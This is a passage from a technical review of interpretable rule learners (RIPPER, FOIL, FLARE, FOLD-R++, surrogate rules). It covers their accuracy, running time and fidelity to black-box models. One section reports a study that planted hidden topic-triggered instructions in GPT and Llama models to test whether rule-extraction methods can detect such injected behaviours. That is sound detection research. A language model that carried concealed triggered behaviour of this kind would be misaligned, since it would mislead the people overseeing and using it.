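| Logistic regression | 73.7 |
| FLARE, small version | 74.0 |
| FLARE, full version | 77.7 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 77.9 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 78.8 |

Searching for an optimal rule list with CORELS did not help. CORELS finds the best list only among those built from a fixed set of conditions, and to keep that set small, the researchers first had to divide each numeric feature into a few ranges. The best list built from these coarse conditions can easily be worse than a decent list built from finer ones.

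FLARE, the researchers' own method, adds up points from its rules, as SLIPPER does. A condition such as "age is young" can be partly true, so FLARE multiplies each rule's points by the rule's degree of truth. FLARE scored higher than RIPPER on all 42 datasets.

Some of RIPPER's deficit comes from how the researchers ran it. They used the wittgenstein package and trained one model per class. If several models or none matched an example, they predicted the most frequent of the candidate classes, whereas Cohen's RIPPER orders the classes. They also let the decision tree and CatBoost give extra weight to rare classes, which can raise macro-F1, but RIPPER had no such setting. The single decision tree's seven-point lead over RIPPER therefore does not overturn the draw Cohen reported.

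The other large comparison of 2026, *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026), was co-written by RIPPER's creator. It tested twelve interpretable learners on eight two-class datasets in more than 4,500 runs. SLIPPER was the strongest rule learner, followed by CORELS, while RIPPER, again run through wittgenstein, was in the weaker group. CORELS beat RIPPER here but lost to it in the other study, so their order depends on the datasets and the measure.

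Kumar and colleagues also isolated the effect of boosting by keeping SLIPPER's setting but replacing its reweighting with a covering loop. With 2,000 training examples, the average error was 21.3 per cent with boosting and 22.6 per cent with covering. With 100 examples, the difference was only half a percentage point. SLIPPER used an average of 8.9 rules with 2,000 examples, so its lower error did not require a long list.

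They then replaced the search for each rule with a language model, which was given up to 100 examples and wrote one rule as a short program. This learner, CLIPPER, had a lower error than RIPPER at every training size they compared. It also had a lower error than SLIPPER at most sizes when the prompt included the best single condition for each attribute. When the researchers changed the names of attributes and values to meaningless codes, the average error rose from 22.7 to 23.8 per cent. So some of CLIPPER's accuracy came from the meanings of the words, which FOIL and RIPPER don't use. Using those meanings might bring learned rules closer to the ones Michalski wanted, which an expert could have written, but a lower error rate is weak evidence that it does.

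### What readability costs

Rudin disputes the common view that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables with meaningful attributes. Many different models usually fit such data similarly well, so at least one is likely to be simple. A readable model also helps people notice mistakes in the data, and correcting these and retraining may produce a more accurate system than the black box.

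The explainable boosting machine provides the best support for this in the 2026 results. It learns a curve for each attribute and for a few pairs of attributes, then adds up their values. A person can plot every curve. It scored less than one point below CatBoost on the 42 datasets and came similarly close on a second collection of 38 tasks. Results on the COMPAS re-arrest data, one of Rudin's main examples, also fit the argument. With 1,200 training examples, SLIPPER and two other interpretable learners in the study by Kumar and colleagues all had error rates of about 33 per cent.

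This is good evidence that some interpretable models lose very little accuracy, but poor evidence about RIPPER, which loses a good deal in most comparisons with boosted trees. The accurate interpretable models reach a decision by adding up many small pieces of evidence, while RIPPER's rule sets rely on a single rule for each decision.

The experiments with FLARE show roughly what the difference costs:

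- With 18 rules, FLARE scored 72.0, and with 33 rules of 1.4 conditions each it scored 74.0.
- About 270 rules, from eight models averaged together, scored 77.2.
- Letting only the five strongest rules count in each prediction lowered the score by about 3 points. Letting ten count lowered it by about 1.

*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026), by the same two researchers, found a similar pattern on 30 datasets. The paper's method was 79.2 per cent accurate with about forty rules and 83.2 per cent accurate in its largest version. Short rule lists from another recent learner did much worse.

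The choice also depends on the kind of explanation a person wants. A single RIPPER rule can be enough to determine a prediction. The arithmetic of a model with 270 weighted rules explains a prediction completely and faithfully but takes far longer to follow. Someone who has to give a refused applicant a reason in one sentence may give up several points of accuracy to have a single rule, but someone filtering spam probably would not.

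Rudin's point about correcting the data is harder to test. Benchmarks fix the data in advance, so they leave out the correction stage, where readable rules might help most.

### Accurate predictions from poor rules

A model can be highly accurate even if its rules describe nothing real, or if it has no rules at all. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, several learners had an error rate of exactly 4.9 per cent on the stroke data in all ten runs. That is almost certainly the share of patients who had a stroke, which would mean these models reached 95 per cent accuracy without any rules, by predicting "no stroke" for everybody.

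*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) compared existing learners on twelve datasets and found that accurate rule sets often cover few examples. In one case, more than 65 per cent of the examples matched no rule. Such examples receive the default class, and correct defaults count towards accuracy just as correct rules do. The study lists RIPPER among the learners with limitations. Another learner, DefragTrees, covered many more examples, but on seven of the twelve datasets it needed rules with eight or more conditions.

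In the FLARE experiments, the researchers built thirty decision trees entirely at random, turned their leaves into rules and fitted only the weights. These rules scored 72.2 on the 42 datasets, while RIPPER, which grows and prunes its rules, scored 66.6. With enough rules, good weights can make up for randomly chosen conditions.

The researchers also created four artificial problems in which they knew the correct rule for each class. Every version of FLARE classified the test examples perfectly, even when its conditions stayed as the computer had randomly set them. But the versions differed in how many of the correct rules they reproduced exactly. One version reproduced 90 per cent with a proper search for conditions and 42 per cent without it, while a smaller version reproduced 46 and 8 per cent. Test accuracy therefore did not show which models had recovered the true rules.

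The true rules are unknown for real data, so odd rules can remain in a model. One FLARE model uses American census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It has 35 rules, nearly all of them easy to read. One rule gives points for low income if a person's "fnlwgt" is very low, but that attribute is a statistical weight from the survey and doesn't describe the person's life. Another rule treats high capital gains as strong evidence of low income, while a third treats very high capital gains as strong evidence of high income.

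The diabetes rule from Nössig and colleagues, which uses ranges for blood pressure and insulin, may have a similar flaw. The researchers filled in missing measurements by "taking the median of the target value", which probably means that each patient received the median for people with the same diagnosis. If so, diabetic patients with no insulin reading all got one number and healthy patients with no reading got another, and the rule's insulin range of 140 to 170 could be picking out a filled-in number. If the test patients' records were completed in the same way, the rule would look accurate on them too, but it would be useless for a new patient who has not yet been diagnosed.

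## Running time on large datasets

Most of the benchmark problems above have a few thousand training examples at most, but an insurer can have half a million bills to learn from. Cohen built RIPPER mainly to handle large, noisy data quickly. Speed matters for explanation too, because if a rule learner is too slow to finish, people may have to use a black box and try to explain it afterwards. The number of rules a program works with affects both how long it runs and how much a person has to read.

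### Why late pruning is slow

Cohen showed in 1993 that full reduced error pruning, which builds an overfitted rule set and then cuts it back, can take time proportional to n^4 on noisy data, where n is the number of training examples. C4.5rules takes time proportional to about n^3, and IREP takes time proportional to n log² n, according to Fürnkranz and Widmer's analysis.

| Method | Growth | Effect of going from 50,000 to 500,000 examples |
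|---|---|---|
| Full reduced error pruning | n^4 | 10,000 times as long |
| C4.5rules | n^3 | 1,000 times as long |
| IREP | n log² n | about 15 times as long |

The differences in running time come mostly from the size of the rule set each method starts with. Suppose 20 per cent of the labels in an e-mail collection are wrong. A learner that fits the data exactly needs extra rules for the wrongly labelled e-mails. Their number grows in proportion to n, the number of e-mails, so the starting rule set does too, even if three rules would describe spam well.

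To get back to three rules, reduced error pruning has to make on the order of n deletions. Before each deletion, it compares on the order of n possible deletions, and testing each one can require checking n examples against n rules. Multiplying these factors gives a running time on the order of n^4.

C4.5rules takes its rules from an unpruned decision tree, so the number of rules also grows with n. It searches from eleven starting points: no rules, all the rules, and random samples of 10 to 90 per cent of them. When n is large, every starting point except the empty one has far too many rules, so the program again needs about n changes, each chosen from about n options. Cohen adds that a greedy search this long is likely to miss the best rule set.

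Because IREP prunes each rule before starting the next, the number of rules it builds depends on the concept and hardly at all on n, the number of training examples. Each new condition might remove half of the remaining wrongly labelled examples, so growing a rule takes about log n conditions. Pruning adds a second factor of log n to the running time. RIPPER's optimisation pass takes time proportional to n multiplied by the size of the rule set it revises, and that size is usually about right already.

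These running times depend on the rule set staying small. In 1993 Cohen proposed another fast method, Grow, and calculated its running time assuming that its rule sets would be about as large as the true concept. A year later, Cameron-Jones showed that Grow overfits noisy data and therefore also takes time proportional to n^4.

### Cohen's timings

Cohen timed IREP and RIPPER2 on an artificial problem with 20 per cent of the labels wrong. An example is positive if *a* and *b* are true, if *b*, *c* and *d* are true, or if *d*, *e*, *f* and *g* are true. Twelve other yes-or-no attributes are irrelevant. With 500,000 examples, IREP took about 7 minutes and RIPPER2 took 61 minutes on a 150 MHz processor. The ratio between their times was roughly the same at every dataset size, so RIPPER2's extra passes did not change how running time grew with the number of examples.

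Cohen estimated that C4.5rules would need 79 years of processor time for the same data. He extrapolated from smaller runs using a cubic curve, which gives about 42 minutes for 5,000 examples. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, C4.5rules would still need about a month.

C4.5 grew a decision tree from the 500,000 examples in less than 400 seconds, so nearly all of the 79 years would go into turning the tree into a short rule set. The trees were about as accurate as the rules from C4.5rules. RIPPER's large speed advantage is therefore over other rule learners, and people who were content with a decision tree could already get one quickly from C4.5.

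### What FOIL spends its time on

FOIL's running time depends on how many literals it has to score and how many tuples it scores them on. Zeng, Patel and Page (2014), in *QuickFOIL*, estimate the number of candidate literals for one relation as

```
(v + k - 1)^k
```

where v is the number of variables already in the rule and k is the number of arguments the relation takes. With two variables and a two-place relation like linked-to, this gives 9 (the exact number is 8). With six variables and a three-place relation, it gives 512. FOIL repeats the search for every relation and at every step of every rule.

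New variables also multiply the tuples, and Zeng and colleagues point out that this can raise a literal's FOIL gain. In a variant of their example, FOIL learns when Y is an uncle of X from four positive and four negative pairs. Suppose X has ten sisters in two of the positive pairs and one sister in every other pair. The literal "Z is a sister of X" excludes no pairs, but it turns the four positive pairs into 22 triples and the four negative pairs into four. The share of positives rises from 50 to 85 per cent, for a gain of 3.0. The literal "Y is a brother of Z" excludes three of the four negatives and keeps all the positives, but its gain is only 2.7.

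FOIL would therefore choose the useless literal and then score later literals on 26 tuples instead of five. The rule would also contain a pointless condition about sisters unless the final trimming removed it.

The closed-world assumption adds more tuples. When Quinlan had FOIL learn how to join two lists, the data contained 69 lists and list elements, which makes about 330,000 possible triples. He gave FOIL a random 10,000 of the negative triples, and it found a correct definition in 188 seconds. Sampling is risky because a wrong rule appears to have no errors if all the negative triples it covers are outside the sample.

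FOIL took longer, 247 seconds, to learn to reverse a list, although that problem had only 4,761 pairs and needed no sampling. One likely reason is that FOIL could also use the joining relation in its rules, and that relation's three arguments add many candidate literals.

QuickFOIL, built by Zeng and colleagues, addresses both causes of long running times. Its score depends partly on the correlation between satisfying a literal and being positive, and a literal that every tuple satisfies has no such correlation, however many sisters X has. QuickFOIL also stores the relations in a database and scores literals using joins, which match the rows of two tables. Many candidate literals need nearly the same join, so QuickFOIL performs it once and shares the result. For a three-place relation and six variables, this cuts the number of joins from the order of 216 to the order of 18. The system also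 skips literals that duplicate one already in the rule, which saves time and keeps the rules shorter.

Zeng and colleagues report that QuickFOIL handles datasets with hundreds of millions of tuples and is often more than ten times as fast as other systems. *Parallel Constraint-Driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) calls it a notable exception among relational learners, many of which struggle with large numbers of examples. But like FOIL, QuickFOIL has difficulty with recursive definitions such as can-reach, cannot invent relations missing from the data, and does not guarantee the best rules.

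### Learning from clusters

A different way to save time is to divide the data. Nössig, Hell and Moser (2022) do this in *Rule Learning by Modularity*, and they leave the rule learner itself unchanged. To learn rules for a handwritten zero, the method works as follows:

1. Compress each image from 784 pixels to a short list of numbers, for example its 50 principal components, which retain most of the variation between images.
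2. Use the compressed images to sort the zeros into up to five clusters of similar images. Sort the other digits into up to 30 clusters and take a quarter of the images from each.
3. Add this sample of other digits to each cluster of zeros. Run FOIL or RIPPER on each combined set, using the original pixels, and put all the resulting rules into one rule set.

With three clusters, the zeros divided into straight, round and slanted ones. Each group is easier to describe than all zeros together, and the computer can work on the clusters at the same time. The compressed numbers only determine which examples go to the learner. Rules that contained these numbers would probably be very accurate, but nobody could tell what the rules meant.

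| Data | Learner | Seconds, whole data | Seconds, clustered | Accuracy, whole data | Accuracy, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental bills | FOIL | 238,865 | 5,320 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| Dental bills | IREP | 3,588 | 2,900 | 84.3 | 81.6 |
| Dental bills | RIPPER | 66,743 | 18,140 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| MNIST digits | FOIL | 1,960 | 309 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| MNIST digits | IREP | 2,242 | 1,500 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
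| MNIST digits | RIPPER | 8,292 | 2,770 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | FOIL | 2,221 | 218 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | IREP | 300 | 158 | 72.7 | 69.2 |
| IMDB film reviews | RIPPER | 914 | 356 | 71.2 | 75.2 |

On the dental bills, FOIL's time fell from nearly three days to an hour and a half, and RIPPER's from 18.5 hours to five. RIPPER ran about three to four times as fast on every dataset, roughly as expected from running up to five clusters at once. FOIL's 45-fold gain on the bills is too large to come from that alone, and perhaps also comes from the smaller problems or from learning several classes in parallel.

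Accuracy barely changed in most rows. A year later, the same group reported accuracies that differed from these by up to about three points, so a one-point change means little.

However, the accuracy figures do not reflect a fall in precision, the share of a program's predictions of a class that are right. On the bills, RIPPER's average precision over the types of service fell from 76.9 to 63.1 per cent and IREP's fell from 76.0 to 62.5, while FOIL's stayed at about 50. Nössig and colleagues blame the low averages on two very small classes. Sampling may also have contributed. FOIL worked best with all the negative examples, but RIPPER and IREP usually received a quarter of them and so never checked their rules against the rest. A rule for a rare service that looks reliable on a quarter of the other bills may wrongly match many of the remaining ones.

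### Newer relational learners on a toy task

Nössig and colleagues also tried to replace FOIL with newer programs from inductive logic programming, the field that studies learning first-order rules. As a toy task, each program had to learn that a row of pixels belongs to the target class if its first and last pixels are black. They then lengthened the row towards the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

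| Program | Result on the toy task | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Progol | Learned the rule at 784 pixels in a second | On real digits, it mostly returned the training images as rules |
| LIME (unrelated to the explanation tool) | Did not compile for more than 252 pixels | The old program code |
| Popper | Learned it only below 100 pixels | The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the length |
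| Aleph | Learned it only below 15 pixels | Overfitting |
| dNL-ILP | Learned it only below 15 pixels | Users must supply background knowledge as lists of examples |
| ILASP | Learned it for at most 5 pixels | Building rules up from examples creates a huge search space |
| FastLAS | Did not learn it | The same as for ILASP |

Another program, ∂ILP, can learn only rules with two conditions, because longer ones would take too much memory. Progol produced some usable rules for zeros after the researchers shrank the images to 7 by 7 pixels, but it took more than 200 hours and found only 71 per cent of the zeros. FOIL and RIPPER took at most five minutes and found more than 98 per cent.

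These failures are weak evidence of how well the newer programs learn relations. Most of them are designed to learn complicated programs from a few examples, while a row of pixels is ordinary attribute data with no relations in it. Someone with more experience of Aleph or ILASP might also have got further. FOIL could handle the data because its greedy search never lists whole rules in advance.

### How "nearly linear" can mean 18 hours

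Cohen describes RIPPER's running time as nearly linear in the number of examples, yet RIPPER took 18.5 hours on the dental bills. Both can be true because "nearly linear" describes how the time grows when nothing else changes. Cohen's timing problem was small in every other respect, with 19 yes-or-no columns, two classes, and a true concept of three rules.

RIPPER considers every column for each condition it adds, so the number of columns affects its running time. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, or 47 million values, about five times as many as in Cohen's 500,000 examples. RIPPER also has to learn rules for ten digits, which makes the work roughly 50 times that of Cohen's test. It took 2.3 hours, about twice as long as in Cohen's test, on a far more modern processor.

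Numeric columns can take much longer to process than yes-or-no ones. Wang and Gupta (2021) explain in *FOLD-R++* that a simple learner tries every distinct value as a threshold and checks all the examples each time. With 500,000 bills and 10,000 different prices, that is five billion checks for one column. A faster learner counts the positive and negative examples at each price, then goes through the prices in order, keeping running totals. This gives the counts for every threshold with one pass through the bills and one through the prices.

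This probably does not explain the 18.5 hours, because Nössig and colleagues used the wittgenstein package, which divides each numeric column into ten ranges. The package may simply be slower than Cohen's program.

The most important factor is probably the number of rules. Wang and Gupta ran RIPPER on two datasets with 24 columns each, one of credit card customers and one of Australian weather records:

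| Data | Rows | RIPPER's time | RIPPER's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 30,000 | 47 seconds | 38 |
| Rain in Australia | 145,460 | 2,851 seconds | 175 |

The weather data have about five times as many rows, but RIPPER took 60 times as long. It also learned 4.6 times as many rules. With that many more rows and rules, a learner that goes through the data for each rule would need about 22 times as long. Cohen's near-linear growth holds when more data do not lead to more rules. Larger real datasets may keep containing new small patterns, which would lengthen both the running time and the rule set.

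### Text and the size of the vocabulary

Text is particularly hard for rule learners because each word becomes a column. In their 2022 tests, Nössig and colleagues used only the 1,000 most common words in the film reviews. The full collection of 50,000 reviews yields more than 70,000 words and short phrases. FOIL could handle all of them, but RIPPER ran out of memory and was limited to 20,000.

Nössig, Hell and Moser (2024), in *Rule by Rule*, therefore let the vocabulary grow only when a rule needs it. The program starts with an eighth of the words, learns one rule, and keeps it if its precision on held-back examples is at least 90 per cent. Otherwise it doubles the vocabulary, adds the held-back examples on which the rule fired wrongly to the training data, and tries again. After a fifth attempt, it accepts the rule whatever its precision.

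On 25,000 Twitter posts, some of them offensive, this cut RIPPER's memory use from 30.5 to 13.5 gibibytes and raised its accuracy from 89.3 to 92.6 per cent. But RIPPER's running time rose from about 4 hours to 19, because the program often has to learn several rules to keep one. FOIL's running time fell from 77 minutes to 37. Even RIPPER's original 4 hours is long for 25,000 posts, probably because the dataset has about 8,000 columns.

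The researchers then applied the method to the text of nearly a million lines from dental bills. Memory limited FOIL to 8,000 words and RIPPER to 3,000. They also ignored rules whose measured precision fell below a threshold, and made no prediction when no remaining rule fired.

| Learner | Predictions made | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| FOIL, original | 178,910 | 76.9% |
| FOIL, growing vocabulary, rules above 0.9 | 119,635 | 96.7% |
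| RIPPER, original | 106,230 | 86.6% |
| RIPPER, growing vocabulary, rules above 0.9 | 84,815 | 94.0% |

With the filter, FOIL's rules classify about half of the test bills, and the insurer's staff can deal with the rest. This is a better basis for giving reasons than a rule set that has to classify every bill. When a rule fires, the clerk knows that the prediction is right about 97 times in 100, and no bill gets its class only because every rule failed.

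### Fast learning and long rule sets

A fast learner can still produce more rules than anyone will read. In the clustering experiments, Nössig and colleagues allowed at most 20 rules per cluster, because more rules took longer to learn without improving accuracy much. With five clusters for each of ten digits, the limit was 1,000 rules in total. FOIL learned its rules for MNIST in about five minutes. A typical rule tests eight separate pixels, and reading 1,000 such rules at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours.

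An earlier attempt by Mitra and Baral took far longer, at 160 hours of computing, and produced far more rules, with thousands for nearly every digit. Even a set of 1,000 rules is too long to be a global explanation of how the classifier recognises digits, but a person can still check the rule that decided the class of a single image.

FOLD-R++, the program that Wang and Gupta built, shortens the list by learning rules with exceptions. It might learn that birds fly, find that penguins are counterexamples, and then swap the positive and negative examples to learn a rule for the exception:

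```
flies(X)    <- bird(X), not abnormal(X)
abnormal(X) <- penguin(X)
```

FOLD-R++ has a setting, the exception ratio, that controls how soon it stops adding conditions and starts looking for exceptions. On American census records, it took about 10 minutes and produced hundreds of rules with the ratio at 0, but took about 10 seconds and produced 13 rules with the ratio at 0.5. On the Australian weather data, FOLD-R++ took 223 seconds and learned about 40 rules, while RIPPER took 2,851 seconds and learned 175.

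This comparison overstates FOLD-R++'s advantage somewhat. Judging by Wang and Gupta's accuracy figures, about three quarters of the examples in the census and weather data belong to the class for which RIPPER learned rules. Cohen's version would have learned rules for the rarer class and made the common one the default, which would probably have taken fewer rules. As Wang and Gupta ran it, RIPPER was 70 per cent accurate on the census data and 65 per cent on the weather data, worse than always guessing the common class.

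The rule counts are not quite comparable either. One of the 13 census rules predicts a low income for anyone who is not married, with two exceptions. One exception covers people with large capital gains, but it has three exceptions of its own, including one for people aged 20 or under. A reader has to work through all the levels to find out what the rule predicts for a particular unmarried person. On some small datasets, FOLD-R++ also learned more rules than RIPPER, for example 24 against 10 for autism screening.

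FOLD-SE is a newer program in the same family. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025) also compares it with XGBoost on accuracy and elapsed time. The researchers ran FOLD-SE through a web tool and XGBoost in their own Python program, so any difference in time may reflect the computers as much as the methods.

Sometimes RIPPER has the opposite problem and stops too soon. On the text of the dental bills, the original program was allowed up to ten rules for each of ten types of service, but its description-length test stopped it after two or three for eight of the types. A person could read the resulting rules in a few minutes, but they matched fewer than half as many bills as the rules FOIL learned with a growing vocabulary and no filter.

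## Using learned rules to explain or justify another model

When a rule set makes too many errors or leaves too many cases to the default rule, an organisation may use a black-box model to make decisions and learned rules to explain them. It can train the rules to imitate the black box, or train them on the ordinary labels and look for a rule that supports the black box's prediction. Either way, people read the rules, but the black box at least partly determines the decision, so a fired rule no longer guarantees the prediction.

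### Training rules on another model's answers

To build a surrogate, a researcher runs the black box on a set of examples, replaces each label with the black box's output, and trains a rule learner on the result. RIPPER needs no changes for this. If XGBoost has classified 10,000 e-mails, RIPPER learns rules that separate the ones XGBoost labeled spam from the rest, and the labels it learns from include XGBoost's mistakes. Fidelity is the share of e-mails on which the two models agree, whereas accuracy is the share on which a model's predictions match the true labels.

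A surrogate's agreement with a model and its accuracy on real outcomes can differ widely. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a simple linear surrogate that closely matched a neural network for predicting medical insurance costs, with an agreement score of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs poorly. Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. If a black box flags 5 per cent of e-mails as spam, a surrogate with no rules, which labels every e-mail as not spam, agrees with it 95 per cent of the time, so some studies report an F1 score for each class.

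*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a sample from equality on every possible input. Only equality would let a reader treat the surrogate's rules as guarantees about the black box. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) describes a method that starts from sufficient reasons for a model's single predictions about the nodes of a graph and combines them into general rules. The general rules come with no guarantee, but they still imitated the model well. On Cora, a network of research papers, 77 rules agreed with the model on 90.7 per cent of nodes, while a rival method needed 318 rules to reach 78.6 per cent.

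Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans applied RIPPER to a neural network in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*. The network sorted newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography, with a macro-F1 of 0.82. There were 30,346 possible words, so the researchers first simplified the data:

1. For each post, they calculated whether a slightly higher weight for each word would raise or lower the network's score for the class it had predicted.
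2. They recorded the word as 1 if it appeared and raised the score, as -1 if it appeared and lowered it, and as 0 if it was absent.
3. They kept the 1,000 most informative words and ran JRip, the Weka version of RIPPER, once for each class.

One of the resulting rules predicts electronics if "circuit" is 1, and the network had put all 32 posts the rule covers in that class. Another has ten conditions, nearly all requiring that a word be absent.

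The rules reached an average F1 of 0.80 against the network's predictions. Their precision was 0.95, so when a rule fired, the network had usually chosen the same class. Recall was only 0.69. The network assigned 411 posts to electronics, and the fifteen electronics rules covered 264 of them, leaving the other 147 unexplained.

Even 0.80 is a best case, because Sushil and colleagues ran RIPPER with 50 random seeds and many settings and kept the highest-scoring rule set. Scores typically varied by 10 to 18 percentage points between runs. The counts printed beside the rules also add up to exactly the published precision and recall, so the researchers must have scored the rules on the same posts they had fitted them to. They say they wanted the closest possible description of these predictions, so that any strange rule would reflect the network and not a poor run of RIPPER. That is a reasonable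 aim, but the resulting score doesn't show how well the rules describe the network's behaviour on new posts.

The conditions are also hard to interpret. One rule predicts electronics if "just" is -1 and "use" is 1. A reader can't check this from the post alone, because the signs come from the network and depend on the class it has already chosen. Other rules are easy to read but odd, such as one that predicts medicine from the word "photography". The network may rely on that word, perhaps because of one long discussion in the medical newsgroup. But the researchers warn that when several words usually occur together, RIPPER may pick only one of them, so the network might be responding to a different word in the same posts.

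### Letting a black box choose FOIL's conditions

Farhad Shakerin and Gopal Gupta use a black-box model to improve the rule search. As FOIL adds conditions to a rule, fewer examples remain, so an irrelevant condition is more likely to separate them by chance. A model trained on all the data at once may better identify which features matter.

*Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018) applies their first program, LIME-FOLD, to XGBoost. LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of a case, has the black box classify them, and fits a weighted sum to the classifications, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The features with the largest weights form the explanation. For one heart patient, LIME kept three of thirteen features. LIME-FOLD reduces every training example to its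 LIME features, labels it with XGBoost's output, and runs FOLD, an extension of FOIL that learns rules with exceptions.

FOLD with LIME averaged an F1 of 0.89 across ten datasets, compared with 0.82 for Aleph, one of the relational learners that Nössig and colleagues could not scale to images. It isn't clear that LIME caused the difference, because Aleph's average stayed at 0.82 when given the same LIME-filtered data, and the paper reports no results for FOLD without LIME.

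Two years later, in *White-box Induction From SVM Models*, Shakerin and Gupta (2020) used learned rules to explain support vector machines, which classify a new case by its similarity to certain training cases, called support vectors. Shakerin and Gupta's program, SHAP-FOIL, picks the support vector that is the closest match for the most remaining cases and builds a rule around it. It chooses the rule's conditions using SHAP, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature, and adds them in order of contribution size. For a numeric feature, the condition is a range that includes all the cases matched to that support vector. If the rule is accurate enough, SHAP-FOIL keeps it and removes the cases it covers. It then moves on to another support vector.

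On the heart disease data, this produced six rules. One predicts disease when a thallium scan shows a reversible defect, the patient's chest pain is of the type labelled "asymptomatic", and exercise brings on angina. The reported F1 scores must measure agreement with the diagnoses, because the support vector machine gets only 0.80 on these data and would get 1 if compared with its own predictions. Shakerin and Gupta nevertheless say that the high scores demonstrate the rules' fidelity to the machine.

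The accuracy figures also limit how closely the rules can match the machine. The machine classified about 80 per cent of patients correctly and the rules about 90 per cent. If both were tested on the same patients, they disagreed on at least about 10 per cent of them, and possibly as many as 30 per cent. The rules may well be the better classifier, but these disagreements make them a less accurate description of the machine. SHAP-FOIL is easier to defend as a way to learn good rules with a black box's help than as a way to explain the black box.

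### Conditions taken from inside the model

A neural network transforms its input layer by layer, and a rule could test these intermediate values instead of words or pixels. Nössig and colleagues decided against this because nobody could tell what the conditions meant, which is also why they kept compressed numbers out of their rules for digits.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, try to avoid this problem by naming the hidden values. They fine-tuned small language models to classify text, for example as spam or sarcastic, then translated each hidden state into the vocabulary words that score highest for it. A typical condition is that "bad" appears among these words somewhere in the message. For each task, J-Miner selects the 16 conditions that best separate the classifier's two outputs and searches for a rule with at most five conditions.

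These short rules agreed with the classifier on 69 per cent of new messages when detecting sarcasm and 98 per cent when detecting spam texts. Over six tasks, a weighted sum of all 16 conditions agreed with the classifier 88.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.7 per cent for a sum based on 16 words from the text itself.

The names can mislead, though. When a condition holds, the word it is named after appears in the message only about 10 per cent of the time. For the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the condition "amazing" holds because the method read that word from the hidden state at "soooo". A reader who thinks the rule is about the word "amazing" would apply it wrongly. The names make the hidden values easier to discuss, but the worry Nössig and colleagues raised still partly applies.

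Gao and colleagues also tested whether their rules could run without the language model. They trained a much smaller model to predict the 16 conditions from the text and left the weighted sum unchanged. The small model got all 16 right for only 18 per cent of messages, yet agreement with the classifier rose from 88.8 to 91.1 per cent. When they also trained it to match the classifier's final answers, agreement rose to 93.3 per cent, but it predicted the conditions less accurately. So fidelity can rise even as the stated reasons become less like what happens inside the classifier.

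The classifier's mistakes are a more demanding test, because a surrogate that has only learned the task will often get those cases right and so differ from the classifier. The classifier got 281 messages wrong, and the weighted sum matched its output on 66 per cent of them. When the researchers refitted the weights to the true labels, the sum still matched on 64 per cent, so most of this agreement came from the conditions themselves rather than from fitting the weights to the classifier's outputs.

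They also tested whether the conditions pointed to words that influenced the classifier's score. When they deleted the words where the most influential condition appeared, the score moved in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of random words. In one case, removing "dark" and "shameless" changed a message's classification from toxic to not toxic, while removing "won" and "best" did not. This is better evidence of why the classifier made its decisions than any agreement rate, although deleting words can affect several conditions at once.

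### Checking surrogates against known reasons

Researchers rarely know the true reasons for a black box's decisions, so they can't tell whether a surrogate model has correctly identified them. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, solved this by giving five GPT and Llama models extra instructions that applied only to certain topics, so that some of the reasons were known in advance. One instruction called for an explanation several paragraphs long if the topic was uncommon and at least moderately positive.

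Each model rated thousands of topics on eleven scales, including how common and how positive they were, and then wrote an explanation of each topic. Sovrano measured properties of these texts, such as length and readability, and gave the ratings and measurements to programs that extract rules. The programs had to find 14 links in each model between ratings and the changes they triggered.

RuleFit, an established method that collects rules from boosted trees, ranked the exact planted rule first in 31 per cent of cases. Sovrano's RuleSHAP, which gives priority to features with large SHAP contributions, did so in 57 per cent. But the top-ranked rules from the two methods were almost equally good at predicting when an instruction applied, with median correlations of 0.75 and 0.76. A user who compared only these predictions would have no reason to prefer RuleSHAP, even though it found the real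 trigger more often.

RuleSHAP also returned 2,316 rules for GPT-4o. Its top rule for the behaviour described above was exactly right, but a user who did not already know the correct rule would have to trust the ranking.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts if-then rules from language models that judge other texts. As is usual, there is no known correct explanation to check these rules against. For one judge, the rules agreed with its verdicts on between 71 and 98 per cent of cases across five safety datasets. Sovrano's results suggest that even 98 per cent agreement would not settle whether the judge follows those rules.

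*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore requires more than agreement from a surrogate rule. The rule must reproduce the model's degrees of confidence and come within three percentage points of its accuracy. It must also agree with the model case by case, scoring at least 0.8 after correction for chance. With two equally common classes, that means 90 per cent agreement, which J-Miner's five-condition rules reached on two of six tasks. Finally, the researchers alter the model so that only the parts the rule refers to still work, and the rule must still match it. This test can catch a rule that agrees with the model for the wrong reasons.

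### Rules that vote, with a black box as the decider

Nössig and colleagues use rules differently in their voting approach. They train FOIL and RIPPER on the true labels and bring in a black box, which they call the decider, only when the rules don't settle the matter. The decider is XGBoost for most datasets and a neural network for images. Each case goes through up to four steps:

1. If FOIL and RIPPER predict the same class and each has a rule that fires for it, the method returns that class.
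2. Otherwise the method consults the decider. If one of the learners has a fired rule for the decider's class, the method returns that class with that rule as its justification.
3. If neither does, the method looks for a rule for the decider's class with at least 70 per cent of its conditions met. If it finds one, it returns the decider's class as "partially justified".
4. If there is no such rule, the method makes no prediction.

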